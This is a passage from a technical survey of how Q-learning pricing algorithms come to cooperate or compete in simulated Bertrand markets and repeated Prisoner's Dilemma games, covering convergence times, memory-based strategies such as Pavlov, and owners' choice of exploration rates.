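Xu and Zhao measured this effect in a simulated Bertrand market with 100 prices between 0.1 and 1. They set ε to 10⁻¹⁰ and calculated the long stretches between explorations with a formula instead of playing them round by round. They report convergence times in units of 1/ε rounds, so a time of 1,000 here means 10 trillion rounds. The table summarizes 960 combinations of parameters, with 100 runs of each:

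| How the two firms explore | Median time | Longest recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| Both try any price at random | 1,700 | 6.1 billion |
| One tries any price, the other only its best reply | 57 | 5,100 |
| One tries any price, the other never explores | 2,100 | 140,000 |
| Both try only their best reply | 560 | 84,000 |

When both firms explored at random, 7% of the combinations did not reach the equilibrium before Xu and Zhao stopped the simulation. All combinations in the other rows reached it. When one firm did not explore at all, the median time was slightly longer, but the extreme delays disappeared. More exploration therefore does not always speed up learning, even though the theorem requires some.

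### Length and drift

To explain these times, Xu and Zhao treat learning as a random walk along a line of L steps that ends at the Nash state. After each unit of time, the pair moves one step closer with probability p, one step back with probability q, or stays where it is. The difference p − q is the drift. If p and q differ, the expected time to reach the end from the far side is

L/(p − q) + q/(p − q)² · [(q/p)^L − 1]

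and if they are equal, it is L(L + 1)/(2p). The next table applies these formulas to three made-up cases:

| Length L | p = 0.06, q = 0.04 | p = q = 0.05 | p = 0.04, q = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 900 | 4,200 | 500,000 |
| 40 | 1,900 | 16,400 | 1.7 billion |

Doubling the length roughly doubles the time when the drift is positive, but the time grows exponentially with the length when the drift is negative, because the pair then needs a long run of chance moves against the drift to reach the Nash state.

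The learning rate and the discount factor affect length and drift differently. Xu and Zhao split each update into two parts. The first moves the Q-value toward the discounted value of the payoff just received, at a rate of α(1 − γ), and the second moves it toward the player's highest Q-value, at a rate of αγ. The second part is zero for the preferred action, so it matters only when a player explores. This part exaggerates the Q-values of low prices.

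In their model, the length of the walk depends only on α(1 − γ), and slower learning from payoffs makes it longer. The drift depends only on αγ and on how the firms explore. A larger αγ strengthens the repairs, and if both firms explore at random, the drift turns negative at an αγ of roughly 0.02. In simulations over the same range of α(1 − γ), the longest time rose sharply, from about 100,000 with αγ = 0.01 to 1.2 billion with αγ = 0.02.

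The model accounts for 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the convergence times, but it is a simplification. L is an estimated distance, not a count of actual states, and Xu and Zhao chose the two assumptions about length and drift partly because they needed such restrictions to estimate the model.

A higher discount factor slows convergence in both ways, since it lowers α(1 − γ) and raises αγ. At α = 0.15, their fitted values imply a length of about 7 steps for γ = 0.5, 20 for γ = 0.75 and 80 for γ = 0.9. The drift is negative in all three cases, so the expected times are about 600, 35,000 and several trillion. This sensitivity to γ may be why the evidence on Bertrand competition looks mixed. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that standard learning algorithms often reach the Nash equilibrium when firms sell identical goods, while other simulations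 have found high prices among Q-learners with high discount factors.

Changing the learning rate has two opposite effects. Slower learning makes the walk longer but also improves the drift. With γ = 0.75, the fitted values are:

| α | α(1 − γ) | αγ | Length | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 37 | Negative |
| 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 | 110 | Negative |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 460 | Positive |
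| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 1,350 | Positive |

As α falls, the convergence time first rises steeply, because the walk becomes longer while the drift is still negative. It then drops when the drift turns positive, and rises again as the walk gets longer still. Xu and Zhao found this pattern in simulations at γ = 0.75. At γ = 0.25 and 0.5, the time only rose as α fell, because the drift changes sign while the walk is still short.

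### Eventual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Xu and Zhao also measured convergence times, with ε = 0.00001, in Banchio and Mantegazza's family of games, where a higher g makes defection less tempting. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the players eventually settled on mutual defection even at g = 1.87. On the usual scale, this game's payoffs are (0, 0.65, 9.35, 10), so defecting against a cooperator earns only 7% more than cooperating.

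With the same parameters, cooperation had still emerged in runs of 10 billion rounds when g was about 1.8 or higher. The two results are compatible because the time to reach defection rises sharply with g.

Exploring defection can protect cooperation, even though defection always has the higher payoff in these games. Xu and Zhao explain that a small gain from defecting has much the same effect as a loss. When g is high, trying defection raises its Q-value only slightly above that of cooperation, so it rarely starts a lasting switch. But it also reverses the fall in defection's Q-value after the last spell of mutual defection. A player with a high Q-value for defection abandons cooperation early, before its Q-value for cooperation has fallen far, and can therefore return to cooperation.

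The learning rate α has the same kinds of effect as in the Bertrand market. At g = 1.4 and γ = 0.99, a higher α always brought defection sooner. At g = 1.6, the effect was non-monotonic, and raising γ to 0.99 increased the convergence time modestly at α = 0.05 but sharply at α = 0.15, where the drift turned negative.

The same account fits two findings from other markets. In earlier simulations by Banchio and Skrzypacz, Q-learning bidders bid competitively when the winner paid the second-highest bid, but not when the winner paid its own bid. According to Xu and Zhao, both auctions lead to the same equilibrium in the long run, but bidders take far longer to reach it when the winner pays its own bid. Lambin found that prices fell to the competitive level when an established firm had stopped exploring and only a new rival still explored, which is the case in the third row of the table of exploration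 modes.

### The 48 cooperating pairs of 2006

Waltman and Kaymak's most unexpected result was that 48 of 50 ε-greedy pairs were cooperating after 500,000 rounds, with the payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10), α = 0.05 and γ = 0. Xu and Zhao do not analyze these runs, so the following explanation is inferred from their results.

The theorem assumes a constant ε, but in the 2006 runs ε fell from 1 to 0.0067. While ε was high, pairs could easily leave mutual defection. When ε had fallen to 0.3, after about 120,000 rounds, two players who preferred defection both cooperated by exploration about once in 44 rounds. As with the softmax pairs, a few of these rounds close together could make both players prefer cooperation.

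Once they did, leaving cooperation permanently was difficult. Player 2 would have had to defect alone about 43 times while Player 1 hardly explored, as in the example above. But both players explored equally often, and coupling usually brought them back to cooperation after a period of defection.

Exploration then faded too soon for the process the theorem describes. On the 2006 schedule, each player would have taken its less preferred action only about 340 more times after round 500,000, even if the game had continued forever. A pair that prefers cooperation keeps cooperating without further exploration, so an infinitely long run on this schedule need not end in defection.

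The effect of the learning rate fits this explanation:

| α | Lone defections needed before a player prefers defection | Pairs cooperating at the end, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 43 | 48 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 1 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

Faster learners needed far fewer defections to stop cooperating. But the number of defections needed cannot fully explain how many pairs cooperated. With the payoffs (0, 2, 9, 10) and α = 0.05, a player needs almost as many defections, 41, yet only 13 pairs cooperated. In that game, defection earns 2 more than cooperation against a defector, so pairs needed more luck to start cooperating.

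Xu and Zhao attribute the gap between their theorem and the simulations entirely to speed. This seems incomplete for the 2006 runs. At a moderate ε, players who are defecting can return to cooperation, and a longer run at the same ε would not change that. Xu and Zhao's own simulations support this. Lowering ε made cooperation rarer at moderate values of g, even though the total number of explorations stayed the same. Joint explorations, which help players leave defection, had become much rarer relative to lone ones.

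The random-walk model may also explain why slower learning helped cooperation in 2006 but hurt it when Xu and Zhao lowered α from 0.05 to 0.005. They used γ = 0.99, so lowering α greatly reduced αγ and strengthened the drift toward defection. With γ = 0, αγ is zero at every learning rate, and a lower α only makes the walk longer. If the Bertrand results carry over, the 2006 trend might not have reversed at any learning rate.

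### If learners update every action

All these delays depend on outdated Q-values, so they disappear if learners update every action after each round. Xu and Zhao proved that, throughout their class of games, players who update this way can settle only in the Nash state, wherever they start and even without exploration. If a player's current price is not the best reply to its opponent's, the Q-value of the best reply keeps rising relative to that of the current price until it is the higher of the two.

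Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) found the same contrast in simulated markets. When their algorithms gave no weight to future profits, updating the estimated value of every action led to competitive prices, while updating only that of the chosen action could lead to prices close to the monopoly level. The same three economists had also shown theoretically that the Nash state is the only resting point, but they had not ruled out endless cycles. Xu and Zhao strengthen that result.

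The result requires a game with a single equilibrium. Xu and Zhao cite a study by Decarolis and colleagues of a second-price auction with three unequal bidders and several equilibria. In that auction, updating every action made the bidding less competitive. Xu and Zhao's theorem does not determine which equilibrium learners that update every action would reach.

### Softmax with more than two actions

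Xu and Zhao exclude softmax exploration because their proof counts explorations. Counting works only if all explorations become rare at the same speed, up to constant factors. Under softmax, the speed depends on the Q-gap, so one exploration can be less likely than two others both occurring. They think this favors collusion, but they consider the case of more than two actions much more complex and do not attempt it.

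The structure of their proof suggests why. Under ε-greedy exploration, each step toward the Nash state has a resistance of 1, and no other move between absorbing states can have a lower resistance. Under softmax, the resistance differs from step to step and changes as the players learn. The path out of collusion with the lowest total resistance may then pass through many intermediate prices.

Those intermediate prices could also weaken the protection that softmax gives to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two firms with γ = 0 share a market at a price of 1 and earn 0.5 each. From earlier rounds at lower shared prices, they have Q-values of 0.45 for a price of 0.9 and 0.05 for a price of 0.1. At T = 0.05, each firm is about 3,000 times as likely to try 0.9 as 0.1, so it will often find that a small cut wins the whole market, even though it almost never tries the lowest price.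 All the Q-gaps along the path determine whether prices would then fall to the lowest price or settle somewhere in between.

For softmax Q-learners with many actions, the evidence therefore still comes mainly from simulations. In the Cournot market of Waltman and Kaymak (2008), firms with 41 possible quantities generally colluded, though not fully, but the paper's theorem covers only two quantities. The tree method can handle a similar choice rule for other learners. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) applies it to players who form beliefs about their opponents' behavior and usually but not always choose the best reply. For repeated Cournot games, it gives conditions under which every stochastically stable outcome is collusive. But these players remember past rounds and learn about their opponents' strategies, whereas a memoryless Q-learner keeps only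 an estimate for each of its own actions.

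## Learners that remember the last round

Waltman and Kaymak's learners could not punish a defection because they had no memory of it. A learner that remembers the last round can punish a defection, so mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. It keeps two Q-values for each of the four possible outcomes of that round, eight in all.

The discount factor γ, which Waltman and Kaymak set to 0, becomes essential when learners remember the last round. After each round, the learner moves the Q-value of its action toward the payoff plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. The next state is the outcome of the round just played. The γ term is the same for both actions if the learner has no memory, but with memory, cooperation and defection lead to different states, so the Q-value of defection can include the lower payoffs from a later punishment. At γ = 0 the term vanishes, and defection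 is again the better action in every state.

### Five strategies

A strategy for such a player gives one action for each outcome of the last round, so there are 16 strategies. Five of them matter here:

| Last round | Always defect | Grim trigger | Pavlov | Lose-shift | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Only the other defected | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
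| Only this player defected | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Both defected | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |

Under Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, a player repeats its last action after a good payoff (w or z) and switches after a bad one (u or v).

*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2022) cites earlier proofs that only always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov can be equilibria for such learners when exploration is rare. Always defect is an equilibrium for all payoffs, as it was without memory. Tit-for-tat fails because exploring players reach all four states, so the strategy must give the best action in each. A tit-for-tat player must prefer cooperating to starting a series of alternating defections after mutual cooperation, but must prefer the alternating defections after a lone defection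 by the other player. The opponent is about to cooperate in both cases, so the player faces the same choice and cannot prefer a different action in each.

Against a Pavlov player with the payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10), a defection earns 10 instead of 9. In the next round both players defect and earn 1 instead of 9, and then cooperation resumes. The defector gains 1 and loses 8γ, so cooperating is better if γ is above 1/8. In general, Pavlov is an equilibrium under rare exploration if

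γ > (z − w)/(w − v)

With Littman and Stone's payoffs (0, 1, 3, 5), the right side equals 1, so Pavlov is never an equilibrium. Grim trigger is still an equilibrium if γ is above one half.

Exploration disrupts cooperation far more in the grim-trigger equilibrium than in the Pavlov one. At ε = 0.1, both players cooperate in 2.5% of rounds under grim trigger and 82% under Pavlov. When one grim-trigger player explores, cooperation ends, and both must explore at once to restart it, as with memoryless ε-greedy learners at α = 1. After a lone defection, two Pavlov players both defect for one round and then return to cooperation.

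### Cooperation with correct estimates

The memoryless softmax learners of 2006 cooperated because they had a Q-value of 1 for defection when it would have earned 10. Pavlov players need no such error. With the payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10), γ = 0.6 and almost no exploration, their correct Q-values are:

| Last round | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, or both defected | 22.5 | 18.7 |
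| Only one player defected | 8.7 | 14.5 |

The 18.7 already includes the payoff of 10 for exploiting a cooperator, but it is lower than 22.5 because it also includes the round of mutual defection that follows. A player that tested defection many times would learn this value and go back to cooperating, whereas a memoryless learner with a correct estimate would defect.

Learners with memory can still have incorrect estimates, though. Two lose-shift players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. After mutual defection, following the strategy is worth 15 in this game, but a single defection would be worth 16. The pattern can last only if the players keep underestimating the value of defection, the same kind of error that sustained cooperation in the 2006 theorem.

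### Chance helps learners reach Pavlov

Learners may not find an equilibrium even when one exists. Barfuss and Meylahn studied ε-greedy learners that used Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. Q-learning values the next state by the higher of its two Q-values, while Expected SARSA uses their average, weighted by how often the player would choose each action. They used two sets of payoffs, (−0.2, 0, 1, 1.5) and (−0.25, 0, 1, 1.25).

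They first calculated when Pavlov is an equilibrium. With the first set of payoffs, γ must be above 0.5 if exploration is very rare, above 0.60 at ε = 0.1, and above 0.93 at ε = 0.3. More exploration makes the other player's response less reliable, so players must give future payoffs more weight.

They then removed chance from learning by using the exact average payoff in every update, with γ at 0.99. At α = 1, at most 4 of the 256 possible pairs of strategies led to Pavlov. When α and ε were both below 0.1, up to 40–50% of 250 random starting points led to Pavlov.

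Finally, they brought chance back. The learners played a batch of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, averaged what they had experienced, and only then updated their Q-values. With α = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, more than 80% of 1,000 pairs ended up playing Pavlov. By contrast, in the calculation without chance, more than half of the starting points at this higher learning rate had led to permanent defection.

Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that random fluctuations dislodge pairs of learners from always defect and grim trigger more easily than from Pavlov. In their simulations, the shares of those two strategies rose and then fell, while Pavlov's share kept growing. Their reasoning resembles a stochastic stability argument, but they offer it as a hypothesis and did not calculate how hard each state is to leave.

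Batch learners reached high levels of cooperation after roughly 100,000 rounds, while learners that updated after every round needed about a million. Barfuss and Meylahn therefore think Sandholm and Crites saw little cooperation between learners in 1996 because their trials were too short and included too little exploration. This fits the 1996 finding that learners with longer exploration did better.

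### A proof that learners can escape defection

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that ε-greedy Q-learners that start out defecting in every state can still learn to cooperate. Their proof assumes self-play, meaning both players choose their actions from a single shared table of Q-values.

Their simulations used a game equivalent to (0, 1, 9, 10), with γ = 0.6. The players have just defected and prefer defection whatever happened in the last round. If they never explore, they learn Pavlov under these conditions on the starting Q-values:

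- After mutual defection, the Q-value of cooperation is above v/(1 − γ), the value of defecting together forever, and below (v + γw)/(1 − γ²), the value of alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. In this game, it must be between 2.5 and 10.
- After mutual cooperation, the Q-value of cooperation is above that second value and below w/(1 − γ), the value of cooperating forever. Here it must be between 10 and 22.5.
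- The Q-value of defection after mutual defection is lower than the Q-value of cooperation after mutual cooperation.

Suppose that α = 0.1. After mutual defection, the starting values are 6 for cooperation and 8 for defection. After mutual cooperation, they are 15 and 18. Learning then goes through three phases:

1. Both players defect, and the Q-value of 8 falls toward 2.5. After 12 rounds it is below 6, so they cooperate after mutual defection. They are now playing lose-shift.
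2. The players alternate. Each time they defect after mutual cooperation they earn only 1, and the Q-value of 18 falls. After three such rounds it is 14.8, below the 15 for cooperation.
3. Both players now cooperate after either mutual outcome, which is Pavlov. They cooperate in every round, and the Q-value of 15 rises toward 22.5.

The final estimate for defection, 14.8, is too low, since the correct value against a Pavlov player is 18.7. But once the Q-value of cooperation has risen above 18.7, correcting the error no longer changes the player's choice.

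The first condition requires an optimistic initial Q-value for cooperation after mutual defection. If this value started below 2.5, defection would always look better and the players would never try cooperating. Bertrand and colleagues suggest obtaining suitable initial values by first training the learners with random play. In this game, that gives 12.75 for cooperation and 13.75 for defection in every state, which violates the conditions. At α = 0.1, the players still reach Pavlov from these values through the same three phases, so the conditions, though sufficient, are not necessary.

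With exploration, ε must be small enough for Pavlov to remain an equilibrium, and the learning rate must satisfy

α ≤ C log(1/ε)/log(1/p)

where C is a constant and p is the acceptable probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − p, the players then reach either Pavlov or lose-shift within a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. This is weaker than a guarantee of full cooperation, because two lose-shift players cooperate only every other round and earn an average of 5 instead of 9. The theorem also doesn't give the share of time that the players spend cooperating in the long run, which was the subject of the 2006 theorem.

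Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each combination of α and ε. Low values of both produced cooperation with high probability. When players took the less preferred action in 20% of rounds, they never learned to cooperate. Learners that used a small neural network instead of a table also moved from defection to the Pavlov strategy.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of self-play, in which the players share a table and so change their preferences in the same round. With separate tables, one player could start cooperating after mutual defection while the other kept defecting, and the resulting payoff of 0 would make the first player less likely to cooperate again. Barfuss and Meylahn's learners had separate tables and still mostly reached Pavlov, but no proof covers them.

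### When exploration never stops

Learners that explore at a constant rate switch between strategies indefinitely. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore measured the share of time that pairs of learners with separate Q-tables spent on each strategy. They used ordinary ε-greedy Q-learning with a constant learning rate.

Their prediction compares the smallest Q-gap in Pavlov with the Q-gap in always defect. Under ε-greedy exploration, a larger gap does not make mistakes rarer, but chance must move the Q-values further before a player's preference changes. When exploration is rare, the smallest Pavlov gap is γ(w − v) − (z − w), and the gap in always defect is v − u. Cooperation should therefore dominate if

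γ > [(z − w) + (v − u)]/(w − v)

For ε above 0, the required γ is higher:

γ > 2(z + v − w − u) / ((1 − ε)[2(w − v) − ε(w + z − u − v)])

The next table applies these conditions. "None" means that no discount factor below 1 is enough.

| Payoffs | Memoryless softmax learners, α = 1 | γ above which Pavlov is an equilibrium (rare exploration) | γ above which cooperation should dominate at ε = 0.1 |
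|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 9, 10) | Cooperation | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| (0, 2, 9, 10) | Cooperation | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| (0, 4, 9, 10) | Defection | 0.20 | None |
| (0, 1, 9, 17) | Cooperation | None | None |
| (0, 2, 6, 10) | Tie | None | None |

In the fourth row, raising z from 10 to 17 does not affect the 2006 condition, but it rules out Pavlov because Pavlov players compare cooperation with the actual gain from defecting. In the third row, memory makes cooperation an equilibrium where memoryless softmax learners would defect, although, judging by the Q-gaps, cooperation would probably not prevail under constant exploration.

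Meylahn and Schäfer tested the prediction on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning parameters, with ten starting points each and 200 million rounds per run. The values of α and ε were 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and γ ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. They scored the predictions by macro F1, which combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of actual cases that were correctly predicted, and averages this over the two outcomes. A perfect rule scores 1, and always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5. Their rule scored between 0.85 and 0.95.

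This score depends on a generous definition of cooperation that includes lose-shift. Meylahn and Schäfer also classified the runs by the players' actions. The rule then scored about 0.95 at predicting whether both players defected in at least half of the rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether both cooperated in at least half. Near the boundary, and where the rule predicts cooperation, a large share of the rounds often had only one player defecting. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore interpret the boundary as the point where defection stops dominating, not where full cooperation begins.

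The rule omits α, which is surprising given how strongly the learning rate affects memoryless learners. The narrow range they tested may partly explain the omission. At α = ε = 0.025, the score fell to 0.82, but those runs were too short for the effect of the starting values to disappear. Meylahn and Schäfer proved that slow enough learners keep returning to a certain set of strategy pairs, but only conjectured that the share of time spent on each pair settles to a value independent of the starting point.

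### Learners compared with people

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learners with people in the same games. The payoffs were u = 12, v = 25 and z = 50, with w at 32, 40 or 48. For the human players, γ was the probability of another round. The researchers ran four of the twelve combinations with 240 participants and took the human data for the others from earlier experiments.

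The learners remembered one round and used ε-greedy exploration, with an exploration rate that fell to zero. The researchers trained 1,000 pairs for each combination and measured how often they cooperated. The table gives the human cooperation rate minus the learners' rate, in percentage points. In each cell, the first number is for learners that tried each action in each state about 20 times through random exploration, and the second is for learners that did so about 1,000 times.

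| γ | w = 32 | w = 40 | w = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 / 8 | 21 / 21 | 42 / 45 |
| 0.75 | 19 / 19 | 59 / 60 | 37 / 41 |
| 0.90 | 27 / 36 | 41 / 60 | 23 / 7 |
| 0.95 | 14 / 44 | 27 / −2 | 28 / −4 |

People cooperated more than the less exploratory learners in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The more exploratory learners cooperated more than people only where w and γ were both high. At w = 40 and γ = 0.75, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the less exploratory learners 0.35% of the time, even though Pavlov is an equilibrium there.

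Humans and learners also used different strategies. When w was at least 40 and γ at least 0.9, grim trigger and tit-for-tat accounted for 83% to 95% of the estimated human strategies, while the learners cooperated mainly through Pavlov and lose-shift. At w = 48, lose-shift was the learners' most common strategy, and its spread explains why they cooperated less at γ = 0.95 than at 0.9. More exploration favored Pavlov, as one would expect if lose-shift depends on an outdated estimate. When learners changed partners within larger groups, lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy.

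When w = 32, Pavlov cannot be an equilibrium at any discount factor, because (z − w)/(w − v) is 18/7, which exceeds 1. Kasberger and colleagues consider it an equilibrium at γ = 0.95, and they find it notable that 92% of highly exploratory learners always defected there. Grim trigger can be an equilibrium in this game, but exploration easily disrupts it, so the learners' defection is less surprising.

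The learners cooperated at a high rate at w = 40 and γ = 0.95, although Meylahn and Schäfer's rule predicts defection in this game at every discount factor. Their rule applies only to players that never stop exploring. Here exploration faded, so a pair that was playing Pavlov when exploration stopped could keep playing it forever, even if constant exploration would eventually have led the pair back to defection.

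### Softmax policies that respond to a state

Barfuss and Meylahn, Bertrand and colleagues, Meylahn and Schäfer, and Kasberger and colleagues all used ε-greedy exploration for their main results. Barfuss and Meylahn explicitly leave open whether their findings hold for softmax.

The closest evidence is in Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, players see whether a shared environment is prosperous or degraded. While it is prosperous, the possible payoffs are −1, 0, 4 and 5. Any defection degrades it, and both players then earn nothing until it recovers, with a 5% chance of recovery each round.

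The players don't remember the last round's moves, but the environment records whether someone has defected and imposes the punishment. At γ = 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 40, whereas defecting once and then returning to cooperation is worth about 16. Cooperation can therefore be stable even though the players' estimates are accurate.

This study uses actor–critic learners, which store choice probabilities separately from value estimates. A bonus for randomness keeps them exploring. At a rest point, they choose actions by the softmax formula, with the strength of the bonus in place of the temperature T. Geng and colleagues analyzed them in a slow-learning limit in which the value estimates adjust much faster than the choice probabilities.

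At γ = 0.9 and a bonus strength of 0.5, the players could settle on either cooperation or defection, and about half of the starting points led to cooperation. At a strength of 1.5, the defecting rest point disappeared, and the players reached cooperation from every starting point where they took both actions with positive probability. Still stronger exploration made the players less consistent and weakened cooperation again.

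For memoryless softmax learners in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the equations for the slow-learning limit have only one rest point, at which each player defects more than half the time. When actions affect a state that the players can observe, learning in the same kind of limit can lead to cooperation, and moderate exploration helps the players reach it.

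## When the players choose how their algorithms explore

In the studies so far, researchers decided how the players explore, even when the two players followed different rules. But a firm that owns a pricing program can change its settings, and has reason to if the change raises its profit. So the practical importance of cooperation between learners depends partly on whether self-interested owners would choose the settings that produce it.

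### Choosing an exploration rate

Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, studies a two-stage game. First, two owners each choose an exploration rate ε between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's choice. Their memoryless ε-greedy learners then use these rates to play an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, or a similar game with more actions. Each owner receives its learner's long-run average payoff. The starting Q-values are random. With a discount factor of 0, they lie between u and w for cooperation and between v and z for defection.

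Conjeaud proved that in every equilibrium of this game in which the owners do not randomize, both earn more than v, the payoff from mutual defection. The proof relies on what happens to a greedy learner, which has an ε of 0 and never explores:

- If only one learner is greedy, both end up preferring defection. The greedy one earns (1 − ε/2)v + (ε/2)z, because the other sometimes cooperates by accident. The exploring one earns (1 − ε/2)v + (ε/2)u. With the payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10) and ε = 0.1, these averages are 1.45 and 0.95.
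- If both learners are greedy, each earns at least v in the long run, and some starting Q-values lead to permanent cooperation. If the starting values are uniformly distributed, both players prefer cooperation from the first round in 16% of pairs, so the expected payoff is at least 2.2.

An owner facing an exploring learner can therefore always earn more than v by choosing ε = 0, so it would not choose an ε that earns v or less. An owner facing a greedy learner earns less than v if its own learner explores at all, so its only best reply is to choose ε = 0 too. Two greedy learners are thus an equilibrium.

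### Why a greedy learner stops cooperating

Conjeaud describes the greedy rule as having "limited forgiveness". Suppose a greedy learner with α = 0.05 has Q-values of 9 for cooperation and 1 for defection. If its opponent defects 20 times in a row, the Q-value of cooperation falls to 3.2, which is still above 1, so the learner keeps cooperating. If the opponent then cooperates again, the Q-value recovers.

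After the opponent defects 43 times in a row, the learner's Q-value for cooperation is 0.99 and it switches to defection. It never switches back, because defection never earns less than 1 and the learner never tries cooperation by accident. With a higher initial Q-value for defection, the learner would switch earlier, but mutual defection could then lower that value enough for it to resume cooperating. The switch becomes permanent only when the Q-value for cooperation drops below 1.

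Now suppose the opponent has the same Q-values and explores with ε = 0.01. As in the example for Xu and Zhao's theorem, its greedy action becomes defection after 43 lone defections. It then exploits the greedy learner for about 42 rounds, until that learner stops cooperating. From then on the opponent averages 0.995. Its owner gains 1 per round for a short time, then loses about 8 per round permanently.

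An owner who understands the algorithms can anticipate this loss, and so has a reason not to let their algorithm explore, even though the algorithms do not account for future losses of this kind when they choose actions. The prospect of retaliation can therefore affect which algorithm an owner chooses in this game, without affecting which action the algorithm chooses.

### How much cooperation the theorem guarantees

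Conjeaud calls any outcome collusive if both owners earn more than v, a condition that is easy to meet when learners explore. With the payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10) and ε = 0.1, two learners that always prefer defection still earn 1.4 each, because exploration makes them cooperate occasionally. They would count as colluding, although their owners would not be in equilibrium, since each could earn more by exploring less.

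The greedy equilibrium also depends on an infinite horizon. With ε = 0.000001, the exploring learner in the example would need about 86 million rounds to learn that defection yields more. Its owner would lose almost nothing in the first few million rounds, but no finite period affects the long-run average.

Starting Q-values also matter. Greedy learners do much better if each starts with the average of an action's two possible payoffs. With the payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10), the Q-values start at 4.5 for cooperation and 5.5 for defection. At α = 0.05, the learners defect together for five rounds, until defection's Q-value is below 4.5, and then cooperate forever. They reach cooperation this way whenever (u + w)/2 is greater than v.

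But if owners can choose the starting Q-values, mutual defection becomes an equilibrium again. An owner can set both Q-values below every possible payoff, with the value for defection higher. A greedy learner then defects forever, because every payoff raises the Q-value of defection. Conjeaud considers this equilibrium pathological because it makes no use of learning. That is a weak reason to dismiss it, since a real owner could just as easily install a program that always defects.

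### Exploring more than the opponent

When both learners explore, an owner can gain from exploring somewhat more than its rival. With the payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10), each accidental defection against a cooperator raises the owner's payoff by 1 and lowers the rival's by 9. The learner that explores more also discovers sooner that defection yields a higher payoff, so it can exploit its rival until the rival's Q-values also favor defection.

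Conjeaud measured this effect in simulations with α = 0.1, γ = 0.95 and payoffs equivalent to (0, 1.5, 8.5, 10). As one player's ε rose above the other's, the periods in which only that player preferred defection became longer and more frequent, and the periods of mutual cooperation became shorter. The player with the lower ε could protect itself by exploring more too, but this shortened the periods of cooperation further. At very high exploration rates cooperation disappeared, and exploring then only lowered the player's own payoff.

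These incentives lead to a second kind of equilibrium, in which both owners explore more than would maximize their joint payoff. For the payoffs (0, 1, 9, 10), the average equilibrium ε was 0.079. Conjeaud found the same pattern in a market with 15 possible prices, where the owners' best replies mostly led toward the exploring equilibrium and away from the greedy one. Competition over exploration rates thus reduced collusion but did not eliminate it.

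The equilibrium payoff fell toward v as the number of players grew, but it fell much less if all players kept ε at 0.079. Conjeaud's explanation is that each player in a large group has less influence on overall cooperation, and so loses less by exploring more.

### Adding a bias toward cooperation

Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, keeps ε fixed and lets each owner choose a bias b. The learner cooperates if

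Q(cooperate) + b > Q(defect)

and updates its Q-values as usual. With b = 0, this is ordinary ε-greedy Q-learning.

In Compte's main example, the payoffs are (−0.5, 1, 2, 2.5). Cooperating with a defector costs a player 1.5 compared with defecting, which is more than the 1 that each gains from mutual cooperation. The discount factor is 0.95, and Compte scales the Q-values so that they are comparable to payoffs per round. The learners start out preferring defection. Without a bias and with ε = 0.1, they did the following over 10,000 rounds:

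| Learning rate | Pairs that left mutual defection | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 1.16 |

At α = 0.5, nearly all pairs escaped defection at some point, but they cooperated in only 16% of rounds. After cooperation broke down, Banchio and Mantegazza's coupling could bring both learners back to it. But if this took too long, cooperation's Q-value fell below 1, and the pair stayed in mutual defection until both happened to explore at the same time.

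A small bias makes learners return to cooperation before this happens. The table gives an owner's average payoff at α = 0.5, with its own bias in the rows and the other owner's in the columns:

| | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.16 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.89 |
| **0.02** | 1.38 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| **0.04** | 1.45 | 1.63 | 1.74 | 1.80 | 1.87 |
| **0.06** | 1.40 | 1.57 | 1.69 | 1.81 | 1.88 |
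| **0.08** | 0.50 | 1.19 | 1.49 | 1.69 | 1.87 |

If neither learner has a bias, an owner can raise its payoff from 1.16 to 1.45 by adding a bias of 0.04. The other owner gains even more, because the biased learner more often cooperates with a defector. It is an equilibrium for both owners to choose a bias of 0.04, which gives mutual cooperation in 74% of rounds, or for both to choose 0.06, which gives 81%. A learner with a bias of 0.08 cooperates too much. It earns only 0.50 against an unbiased learner, which earns 1.89 by mostly defecting.

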